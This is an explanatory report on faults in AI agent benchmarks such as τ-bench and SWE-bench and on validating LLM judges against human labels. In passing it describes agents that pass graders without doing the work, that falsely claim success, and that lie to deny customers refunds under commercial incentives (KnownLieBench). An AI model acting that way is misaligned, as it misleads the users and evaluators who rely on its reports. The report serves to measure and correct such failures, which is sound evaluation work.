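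The checklist has three parts. The first covers task validity, with items on the tools, the environment and the setup of each task. For example, developers should clear everything left from previous runs, keep the reference answers out of the agent's reach, and show with an automatic solver that each task can be completed. The second part covers outcome validity, and its items depend on the type of grader. Text matching should accept equivalent wordings and handle negation. People should review unit tests, and developers should measure how much of the code the tests exercise. A state comparison should allow every acceptable end state and check the parts of the environment the agent had no reason to touch.

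The third part, on reporting, recommends that developers publish their data and code, say which ability they mean to measure, estimate the effect of flaws they could not remove, and give statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench and OSWorld, giving one point for each item satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

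These counts don't show how much the flaws matter, so the researchers also ran experiments to measure some of the effects:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Lenient text matching and an LLM judge that nobody had validated | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
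| OSWorld (browser tasks only) | Changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | The grader counted some attempted attacks as successful | About 33 points too high |

The researchers used CVE-Bench, which was not one of the ten, to show how a developer could repair a benchmark with the checklist. On a few benchmarks, an agent could get a high score without doing any of the work.

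Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks because they were popular and covered different abilities, so seven in ten is not an estimate of the rate among agent benchmarks in general. The point system weights every item equally, although the measured effects range from about one point to more than thirty.

### Errors in the τ-bench airline tasks

The best-documented case is τ-bench. In 19 of its 50 airline tasks (38%), the correct result is a refusal. Zhu and colleagues tested the silent agent described earlier, and it passed only these 19 tasks. Its score of 38% beat the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. The problem is much smaller in the retail tasks, because only 6% call for a refusal. Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, said in his talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025) that every frontier lab has used τ-bench.

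An airline score of 38% or less is not, by itself, evidence of ability. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong, though, because an agent that looks up the ticket, reads the policy and refuses has handled the task correctly. To learn more, a reader needs separate scores for the 19 refusals and the 31 tasks that require a change.

The answer keys had errors too. In late 2025, Amazon researchers audited both sets of tasks for *SABER*, and by Princeton's count they found problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. For example, the airline's policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. In one task, the customer wanted neither, but the key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In a retail task, the key required the agent to exchange a product for the identical product,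 which the shop's policy forbids. Another key accepted three changes to a booking only if they were made in one particular order, although the policy allowed several.

*SABER* also reports that 31 of 50 airline instructions and 53 of 115 retail instructions to the simulated customer lacked necessary detail. In one case, the customer was told to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the grader accepted only one. The paper estimates that such faults limited scores to roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

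A group led from Princeton also audited the airline tasks and learned of Amazon's audit only afterwards. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The answer key contradicted the policy in nine tasks, and the instructions were ambiguous in eight. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

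The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, with both flagging 20 and both clearing 21. They would agree on about 25 by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). That is fairly good for independent reviewers, but the audits still disagree on nine tasks. Five of these are in the "clean" set of 26 that Princeton uses for its reliability scores, because that set follows Amazon's list. In one of those five, according to Kirgis and colleagues, a mismatch of data types makes the grader reject correct actions.

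The faulty tasks greatly lowered measured reliability. Across 13 models, average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. The average model passed 10.4 of the 50 tasks on all five runs, and 10.0 of those were among the 25 kept, so agents rarely or never passed the excluded tasks on all five runs.

Earlier results for GPT-4o show the same pattern. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives a pass^5 of 20.0% for a standard tool-calling agent on all airline tasks. The figure rises to 29.4% without the tasks that had wrong answer keys, and to 32.3% when tasks with faulty customer instructions are also removed. These percentages correspond to 10 tasks out of 50, 34 and 31, so the score rose because there were fewer tasks, not because the agent became more reliable.

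Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and looked for faults only in failed runs. Leaving out tasks that agents fail always raises the average score, whether or not the tasks are faulty. The researchers checked every task by hand, so most of the faults are probably real. But their method could not detect graders that were too lenient, so it would not have found the problem with the silent agent.

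### Repairs and new scores

The Amazon researchers corrected the keys, allowed several valid sequences of actions where the policy did, and wrote fuller instructions for the customers. They released the result as τ-bench Verified. *SABER* reports scores for three models on both versions, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
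|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 had the lowest airline score before the repairs and the highest after them. The original scores were within six points of each other, which could be luck on 50 tasks, so the original ranking was weak evidence of which model was better. With the faults repaired, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Qwen3-Thinking, a gap that a buyer could not have seen in the original scores.

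Princeton dealt with the problem by leaving the faulty tasks out. Princeton HAL publishes one leaderboard for all 50 tasks and another for the 26 clean ones, each with 13 agents. Averaging over the agents gives:

| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

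The highest accuracy rose from 58.8% to 83.1% on Princeton HAL's clean leaderboard. Predictability also rose. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this is because an agent that is rightly confident in a correct solution looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not change on average. Impossible tasks do not necessarily lower it, because an agent that fails consistently also scores well on that measure.

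Sierra fixed the benchmark when it released τ³-bench in March 2026. Barres and colleagues write that many of the corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks came from Amazon's audit, and several from Anthropic. The vendor Future AGI puts the total at more than 75 fixes and notes that the 2024 repository now opens with a warning that its tasks are out of date. Anyone quoting a τ-bench score therefore needs to give the version.

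Some problems remain. *Veritas* (2026), a November paper on generating graders automatically, found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution never changes the database. The evaluation does not score the expected lookups on these tasks, so the grader cannot distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing. The original benchmark had 19 tasks that called for a refusal, and some of the repairs may have added to the number. In the certificate task, for instance, the corrected key no longer includes a certificate, so an agent that does nothing would now match it.

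### The simulated customer as part of the instrument

In a customer-service benchmark, the language model that plays the customer is part of the test, and its mistakes count against the agent. Kirgis and colleagues' list of ambiguous tasks includes one in which the simulated customer confused the direction of a flight, another in which it booked a new flight that the task's author had not intended, and a third in which it cancelled a trip instead of asking for a certificate. In each case, an agent that did exactly what the customer asked could leave the database in the wrong state.

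Errors by the simulated customer affect pass^k differently from errors in the answer key. A wrong key usually fails the agent on every run, so it lowers pass@1 and pass^k by about the same amount. A simulated customer may make an error on one run but not the next, which lowers pass^k more than pass@1. As described earlier, Barres and colleagues found critical customer errors in 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. If every critical error made the agent fail the task, a perfect agent would have a pass@1 of 88% in retail but a pass^4 of only 0.88⁴, or 60%. In telecom, its pass^4 would be 78%. Some of the inconsistency that evaluators attribute to agents therefore comes from the simulated customers.

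The customer's behavior affects what the benchmark measures, even when the customer makes no mistakes. Of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, 13 have the customer press for something the policy forbids. On these, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. Their scores would have differed more if more of the customers had been insistent, and testing with only polite customers would not have revealed that GPT-4 Turbo gives in more often.

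In Sierra's voice benchmark, the simulated customer may have an accent, interrupt, or call from a noisy place on a bad line, and these conditions can strongly affect scores. Barres and colleagues report that voice agents from three providers completed 31 to 51% of tasks with clean audio and no interruptions, but 26 to 38% under realistic conditions. Each range holds for one kind of caller, so neither is the agents' true accuracy.

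An evaluator therefore has to report which model played the customer and use the same one when comparing agents. *SABER* used Claude Sonnet 4, and a different model might follow the same instructions more or less closely. Limiting what the customer can do also helps, as the telecom tasks showed, but it makes the customer less realistic, because a real person may well be confused about the direction of a flight.

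### SWE-bench Verified: tests that accept and reject too much

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the tests in the original SWE-bench were unreliable. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. The tests for those 500 still passed some incorrect solutions and failed some correct ones.

Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues which found that incorrect patches could pass the tests on 26 of 500 tasks (5.2%) because the tests missed important edge cases. Correcting for this changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions. Agents near the top often differ by only a few tasks, so a few wrong verdicts can reorder them.

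The opposite error turned out to be more common. For the reassessment it published in February 2026, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%):

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and required details of implementation that the task did not specify.
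- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the task description did not mention.
- The other seven had various other faults.

In one of the narrow cases, from the Python code checker Pylint, the task is to make a diagram generator read type hints. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the original programmer wrote but which isn't in the task description. A working solution with a different function name fails with an import error. In a wide case, from the algebra library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three problems in one function at once. The task description includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

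The 59.4% fault rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the problems that its model found hard. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500, but the true share may be higher because this audit did not cover the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests evidently don't reject every reasonable solution, but some may accept wrong ones.

Narrow tests also let a model that remembers the project's history pass where an equally good programmer without that memory would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter named "edit_only" that the task does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks.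 Each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). The engineers named tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

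By then, the best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. At least ten points of the top score must therefore have come from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements or knowledge of the original code. So the true score isn't necessarily higher than the reported one, even though most of the known faults make tasks harder to pass.

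Repairing faulty tasks can raise agents' scores without changing their ranking much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958). In one task, the instructions asked for a query in one database language, but the tests were written for another (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nearly every agent that follows the instructions will fail such a task, so the defect lowers all scores without favouring any agent. The faults in the airline tasks, by contrast, affected some models much more than others.

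### Would maintainers accept the code?

Passing the tests, fixing the issue and writing code that a project would adopt are three different things. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether the projects' maintainers would adopt SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the maintainers would have declined to merge nearly half of them.

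Many of the objections concerned readability, code quality or the project's own standards, which unit tests do not measure, so the figure does not mean that nearly half of the solutions were wrong. It still matters to a company that wants an agent to contribute to a large codebase, because its engineers would have to rewrite or reject much of the work. The tests are closer to the right standard for a script that somebody will run once and delete.

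The METR finding also can't be combined with OpenAI's into a single corrected score, because OpenAI found correct solutions that the tests rejected, while the maintainers looked at solutions that the tests accepted. Better tests would accept more of the correct solutions, but they still would not measure whether the code is pleasant for a maintainer to work with.

### Checking a grader before using it

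Four checks would have caught most of the faults described above. None of them is enough alone:

| Check | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | Impossible tasks, broken environments, unstable tests | A wrong or narrow key that matches the reference |
| Run an agent that does nothing | Tasks that award a pass for no work | Lenient tests that require at least some work |
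| Inspect outliers | Tasks that nearly all agents fail or pass, or that better agents fail more often | Faults that affect only some agents or runs |
| Have experts re-grade a sample | Either kind of error, including in the key itself | Rare faults outside the sample |

The reference solution should pass every time. When the *Veritas* researchers ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, 22 failed and another 10 produced no verdict. The researchers attribute this to their own installation, which shows that a grader working on its developer's computers may not work elsewhere. The check is also worth repeating, because the verdict on two SWE-bench Verified tasks changed between runs. But the check would not have exposed the flaws in the τ-bench certificate task, whose reference solution contained the same error as its answer key, or the Pylint task, whose original fix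 uses the function name that the tests require.

The agent that does nothing costs almost nothing to run, and any task it passes needs to be checked. It failed, as it should, on all 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench and a related science benchmark that remained in the *Veritas* study. If the correct result of a task is a refusal, the developer can require evidence of work, such as looking up the reservation and telling the customer why the change is impossible. The evaluator should also publish the do-nothing agent's score beside the others, so that readers can see what an agent scores without doing any work.

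Unusually high success rates can reveal faults in a benchmark, as can unusually low ones. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack in CVE-Bench. They found a fault in the setup, and success rates fell by 10% after they corrected it. Most audits look only at tasks that agents fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified and Kirgis and colleagues did with τ-bench. Developers expect to find unfair tests among the failures, but an audit limited to failures can only raise scores.

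Expert re-grading should therefore cover passes as well as failures. Suppose an agent passes 70% of its runs, and experts find that 10% of the sampled passes were wrong and 20% of the sampled failures were right. The best estimate of its true success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. The overall score was almost correct, but 13% of the individual verdicts were wrong. An organisation that uses the results to decide which kinds of request the agent may handle would make mistakes that don't show up in the overall score.

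Experts are expensive, so an evaluator may want a language model to choose which tasks the experts review. Kirgis and colleagues tested this on the 50 airline tasks, 25 of which the researchers considered faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the faulty ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. Deleting every flagged task would have removed tasks that the researchers considered sound, 12 with GPT-5 and 9 with Claude. If experts had reviewed only the flagged tasks, they would have saved about a third of the work and missed one or two faulty tasks.

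## Checking LLM judges against human labels

Evaluators use LLM judges for questions that code can't settle. To estimate how often a judge is wrong, they have people grade some of the same runs and compare the verdicts. These validation studies often include only a few dozen to a few hundred verdicts, but readers need them to interpret any score the judge produces.

### The steps of a validation study

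An airline might want an LLM judge to decide whether its agent told a customer anything untrue about refunds. The evaluator starts by writing a rubric, which contains the exact question and instructions for doubtful cases, such as when an agent gives the wrong deadline but corrects itself one message later. The human labelers and the judge should use the same rubric, or they may disagree only because they answered different questions.

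The evaluator then samples runs. A random sample of the runs that the judge will grade in practice is the easiest to interpret, and it should include every agent being compared. If untrue statements are rare, a random sample of 200 runs may contain only three or four. The evaluator can add extra runs that the judge flagged, but then has to correct for this oversampling in the calculations.

Two people should label each run independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's labels or the agent's name. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of data-analysis agents, suggests that people are more likely to agree with an automated label when they can see it. A coding agent had sorted failed answers by type of error. When people labelled 200 of these errors without seeing the coding agent's label, they agreed with it 81.5% of the time. For another 200, they saw the label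 and its supporting evidence and only had to say whether it was appropriate. Agreement rose to 89%, even though the researchers had deliberately included borderline cases in the second set.

The two people then discuss the runs they labeled differently, or a third person decides. This step, called adjudication, produces the reference labels. The evaluator should also keep the original labels, because they show how often careful people disagree.

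Evaluators usually revise a judge's prompt several times, and each revision may fit the prompt more closely to the particular runs they have. They therefore revise the prompt on one part of the labelled sample, the development set, and test the final version on a held-out set.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) follows most of these steps. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, gives customer-service agents a commercial reason to deny people refunds and other things they are owed, and a judge decides whether the agent made a false claim. Two annotators independently labelled 60 dialogues without seeing the judge's output, then settled their disagreements. Thirty of the dialogues formed the development set. The other 30 came from experimental conditions not used in development, and the annotators labelled them only after the judge's prompt was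 final.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels produces a confusion matrix, a table of how many good runs and how many bad runs the judge passed and failed. In a random sample, these counts give the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs (2%) contain a violation. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the human labels on the other 980, or 98% of the time, although it is useless. Cohen's kappa exposes this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance would produce, p_e:

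kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

p_e is the rate at which the judge and the people would agree if they gave their verdicts at random but kept their overall pass rates. The judge passes 100% of runs and the people pass 98%, so p_e is 1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02 = 98%. The observed agreement is also 98%, so kappa is 0.

Now take a judge that catches 15 of the 20 violations and wrongly flags 20 of the 980 good runs:

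| | Violations flagged | Good runs flagged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Catches most violations | 15 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 97.5% | 0.53 |

The useful judge has lower raw agreement with the human labels. More than half of the 35 runs it flags are flagged wrongly, so a person should check them, but that is far less work than checking all 1,000 runs.

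Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common violations are. With the same sensitivity (98%) and specificity (75%), the second judge would have a kappa of 0.73 on a sample in which half the runs contain a violation. An evaluator can therefore raise kappa just by choosing a sample that contains more violations. Kappas from different studies are hard to compare without their confusion matrices.

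### Correcting a judged pass rate

The earlier formula for the expected score from an imperfect grader also applies to a judge's pass rate. Collecting the terms that contain s, the agent's true success rate, gives

observed = (1 − specificity) + s × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for s gives

s = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

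If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, it will pass 41% of the outputs of an agent with a true success rate of 30%, and 62% for an agent with a true rate of 60%. Both pass rates are too high, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 30 points to 21. The correction recovers the true rates, since (0.41 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.30 and (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.60.

The denominator measures how informative the judge is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The closer it is to 0, the more the correction magnifies any error in the other numbers.

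### Uncertainty from a small labelled set

The evaluator doesn't know the sensitivity and specificity exactly, because they come from a limited number of labels. To a good approximation, the variance of the corrected rate is

[Var(observed) + s² Var(sensitivity) + (1 − s)² Var(specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 2,000 independent runs, and people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad runs to estimate the judge's error rates. Correcting for those errors gives a success rate of 60%, with a 95% margin of error of ±7.4 points. An evaluator who treated the error rates as exact would report only ±3.0 points. Having the judge grade more runs would barely narrow the margin, which would still be ±6.7 points with an unlimited number of runs.

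The judge adds nothing in this case. Human labels on 200 random runs, without the judge, would have given a margin of ±6.8 points.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same amount of human labelling. People label a random sample of the runs. The evaluator starts from the judge's pass rate on the large unlabelled set, then adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge passes 62% of the unlabelled runs, and in 200 labelled runs it passes 16 that people fail and fails 12 that people pass. The adjustment is (12 − 16)/200, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate is 60%.

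The margin is now ±5.6 points. Without the judge, that would have taken about 290 human labels. A later version of the method gives an unreliable judge less weight, which reduces the margin to ±5.0. Better judges save more labels. If the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, its verdicts plus 200 human labels would give the same margin as about 650 human labels alone, even with the simpler version.

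### Judges that err differently on different agents

The correction formula assumes the judge has the same error rates for every agent. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time, but Agent B ends each run with a confident summary of what it did. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 for Agent A and only 0.7 for Agent B, because the summaries hide some of B's failures. The judge passes 58% of A's runs and 66% of B's.

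If the evaluator applies the average specificity of 0.8 to both agents, the corrected rates are 54% and 66%. The agents are equally good, but the correction widens the apparent gap from 8 points to 11. Correcting with pooled labels can therefore make a comparison less accurate.

The remedy is to label a random sample of each agent's runs and estimate each agent's rate from its own sample. Prediction-powered inference works well here because it doesn't require error rates to be equal. The drawback is the amount of labeling, since 200 labels for each of ten agents comes to 2,000. The evaluator also needs new labels after a substantial change to the agent, the judge or the tasks, since any of these can change the judge's errors.

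### The LongDS-Bench audit

The LongDS-Bench audit by Xu and colleagues is large enough to work through. The benchmark has 68 data-analysis tasks with 2,225 separate requests. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges whether each answer matches a reference answer. Three annotators checked 450 of its verdicts, with one person per verdict. They saw the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, but not what the judge had decided:

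| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Judge: incorrect | 9 | 212 | 221 |

(The paper's text gives 225 verdicts of each kind, but its table adds up to 229 and 221. The difference barely affects the results.)

The judge and the annotators agreed on 419 of the 450 verdicts, or 93.1%. They would have agreed on 50.0% by chance, so kappa is (0.931 − 0.500)/(1 − 0.500), or 0.86.

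It is tempting to calculate the sensitivity as 207/216, or 96%, but the researchers chose the sample by verdict, with about half passes and half failures. The audit therefore directly shows how often each verdict is wrong: 9.6% of passes and 4.1% of failures. It does not directly show how many correct answers the judge passes, because that depends on how common each verdict is in the whole benchmark. The five agents' judged scores average about 41%. The table shows what happens if one keeps the two error rates but changes the mix of verdicts:

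| Share of answers the judge passes | Estimated true rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (the audit sample) | 48.0% | 96% | 91% | 0.86 |
| 41% (the average agent) | 39.5% | 94% | 93% | 0.87 |
| 10% (a very weak agent) | 12.7% | 71% | 99% | 0.77 |

For the average agent, the judge seems slightly lenient, by about 1.5 points. The last row is more speculative, because the judge might make errors at different rates on a very weak agent. Performance this weak does occur in the benchmark, though, where GPT-5.4 scored 10.5% on sports tasks. An exact calculation would also have to reweight the subject areas, because the sample contained equal numbers of answers from six areas, while the benchmark has 19 tasks on geoscience and only three on sports.

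With samples of this size, the true share of wrong passes could plausibly be from 6% to 14%, and the share of wrong failures from 2% to 8%. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% on the benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.6%. Slightly more lenient judging of one agent than the other could produce this 1.9-point gap, even without random variation between runs.

### How four validation studies compare

The judges in recent studies have different kinds of work to do, and this probably explains much of the difference in their results:

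| Benchmark | What the judge decides | Human reference | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongDS-Bench | Whether an answer matches a reference answer | One annotator | 450 | Kappa 0.86 |
| KnownLieBench | Whether an agent made a false claim | Two annotators, adjudicated | 60 | Kappa 0.82 for the judge used |
| ClawTrack | How well an agent worked at one step | Average of three experts | 50 steps, 4 scores each | Kappa 0.85 |
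| PAST-Bench | How good an open-ended result is | Average of two authors | 48 | Within 0.25 of people on 69% |

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 320 tasks from areas such as finance, travel and law, and uses Claude Opus 4.8 to score each step for relevance to the goal, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. The judge works from detailed rubrics. In a sales reconciliation, for example, an agent earns a top score for checking results when it confirms that the matches and exceptions add up to the total number of transactions. Agreement between the judge and experts, measured by kappa, was 0.85, close to the 0.87 among the experts.

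This makes the judge look almost as good as another expert, but the comparison favours the judge. Its scores were compared with the average of three people's scores, which is less noisy and so easier to match than the individual scores the experts were compared with. The 200 scores also come from only 50 steps in 25 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 200 unrelated scores would.

The LLM judge did clearly worse than people in *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents get better at tasks when they can remember earlier sessions. Two of the researchers and the judge each scored the same 48 results from 0 to 1, using the same rubric and evidence. The researchers were within 0.25 of each other on 47 results. The judge was within 0.25 of their average on only 33, and on four it was off by more than 0.5. Xue and colleagues conclude that the judge can supplement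 human judgement but not replace it.

The study's main results are differences of 0.13 to 0.20 between agents with and without memory. If the judge scores both too high by the same amount, the error cancels, but not if memory changes how the agents write and the style affects the scores. The study has only 12 labelled results for each of four abilities, which is too few to tell whether the error cancels.

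### Setting a minimum standard for judges

KnownLieBench is unusual in having a pass mark for the judge. A candidate needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on both the development and the held-out set, and people could reject no more than 15% of the lies it reported. Each candidate graded the 60 dialogues three times:

| Judge | Kappa, development | Kappa, held-out | Reported lies that people rejected | Passed |
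|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 2.4% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.6% | No |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 11.0% | No |

The researchers call the rejected share a "false-positive rate". Under the usual definition in medicine and statistics, that rate would be the share of honest dialogues that the judge wrongly flags, which is a different number. The rule sets no separate limit on missed lies. DeepSeek Chat never accused an agent falsely, so all of its errors were missed lies, and only the kappa requirement detected them.

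Thirty dialogues per set is a small sample for this test. Suppose half of them contain a lie and a judge is right 90% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.80. The judge would need at least 26 correct verdicts on a set to reach a kappa of 0.70, and would fall short on at least one of the two sets about 32% of the time. A judge with a true kappa of 0.60 would reach 0.70 on both sets about 7% of the time. The pass mark therefore rejects most poor judges but also many good ones. Grading the same dialogues three times doesn't solve this, because it adds no new dialogues.

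All five judges also did better on the held-out set than on the set used to develop the prompt. Normally one would expect the opposite, so the held-out dialogues may have been easier.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also reports results from having other judges regrade the same dialogues from three agents. The lying rates they measured differed from those GPT-5.1 measured by 3 to 7 points on average, and by as much as 20 points in one condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed the standard, came closer to GPT-5.1 on this measure than Claude Haiku 4.5, which had passed. But all the judges' grades supported the study's broad comparisons, such as the finding that agents lie more when instructed to, so these comparisons are more reliable than the exact rate for one agent.

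Part of the difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 came from formatting errors rather than judgement. When its output was not in the required format, the grading program counted the dialogue as honest. Leaving these dialogues out reduced its average difference from 6.8 to 5.4 points. Evaluators should count unreadable verdicts separately, because defaulting to "pass" lets software faults raise the score.

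### False claims of success

The judges in these four studies had a reference answer, a policy or a detailed rubric. Judging is harder when the transcript is the only evidence. For example, an agent may write "I have issued your refund" after the refund tool returned an error, and the judge has to detect the error instead of accepting the agent's claim.

Advani and colleagues tested how well LLM judges detect such false claims of success, and no judge had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the chance that the judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a judge has an AUROC of 0.65 and its suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for true claims and one for false. If it were set to catch 80% of the false claims, it would also flag about 62% of the true ones, so an organisation could not use it to decide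 which completed tasks to trust.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so for every judge, at least 30% of the runs it labeled successful were failures according to the experts.

Precision and kappa measure different things, so this does not directly contradict the better results above. A judge's precision falls when the agent rarely succeeds. A judge with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 93%, as estimated for the average agent in LongDS-Bench, would have a precision of only 60% for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. The judges in *AgentRewardBench* are also old, and current models may do better. But a high kappa on one kind of task is no evidence that a judge can recognise false success on another.

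Evaluators can make the judge's work easier by giving it evidence that the agent does not control. In KnownLieBench, code reads the outcome from the environment, so an agent gets no credit for merely saying it issued a refund. The judge must also quote the false claim, and code counts a lie only if the quotation matches something the agent wrote. This rules out invented quotations, but the judge may still misinterpret a real one.

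When code can verify an outcome, the verified results can also help check judged scores. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-32B to judge answers to questions about earlier agent runs. The study gave the same agent six memory systems and compared each system's judged accuracy with the agent's success at playing text games and writing database queries. The correlations were 0.96 and 0.98. This suggests that the judged scores rank memory systems sensibly, although six is a small sample. The correlations do not show whether the scores are too high or too low. In the text games, for example, one system had a judged accuracy of 11.6% but a success rate of 27.5%.

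Replacing the judge with a simple measure of word overlap would change the ranking. The memory system MemoRAG beats MemoryBank by 46% to 34% according to the judge, but scores only 0.18 on word overlap, against MemoryBank's 0.29. Word overlap penalises long answers and different wording, so the judge's ranking may well be right, but only human labels or a verifiable outcome can show whether it is.

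### Known biases

LLM judges can favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described three such biases in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early study of judges that compare two chatbot answers. Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular place, usually the first. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers, even if the extra text is only repetition. Self-enhancement bias, now more often called self-preference, is a preference for the judge's own answers, though the study had too little data to establish it firmly.

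Position bias matters less when the judge grades one run at a time, as most agent evaluations do. Verbosity bias can still matter, because agents differ in how much they write about their own work. Evaluators can test for it without human labels by changing only what the agent wrote about its work. For example, they can add "I have verified that every step is complete" to the end of failed runs and count how many verdicts change.

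Self-preference is a concern because many benchmarks use one of the competing models as the judge. *ClawTrack* uses Claude Opus 4.8, which also has the highest average score for the quality of its steps. *LongDS-Bench* uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came last of five. Neither result shows whether the judge was biased, since Claude may deserve first place and DeepSeek might have scored even lower with another judge. In *AMA-Bench*, all the memory systems use the same model to write their answers, so self-preference should affect them about equally.

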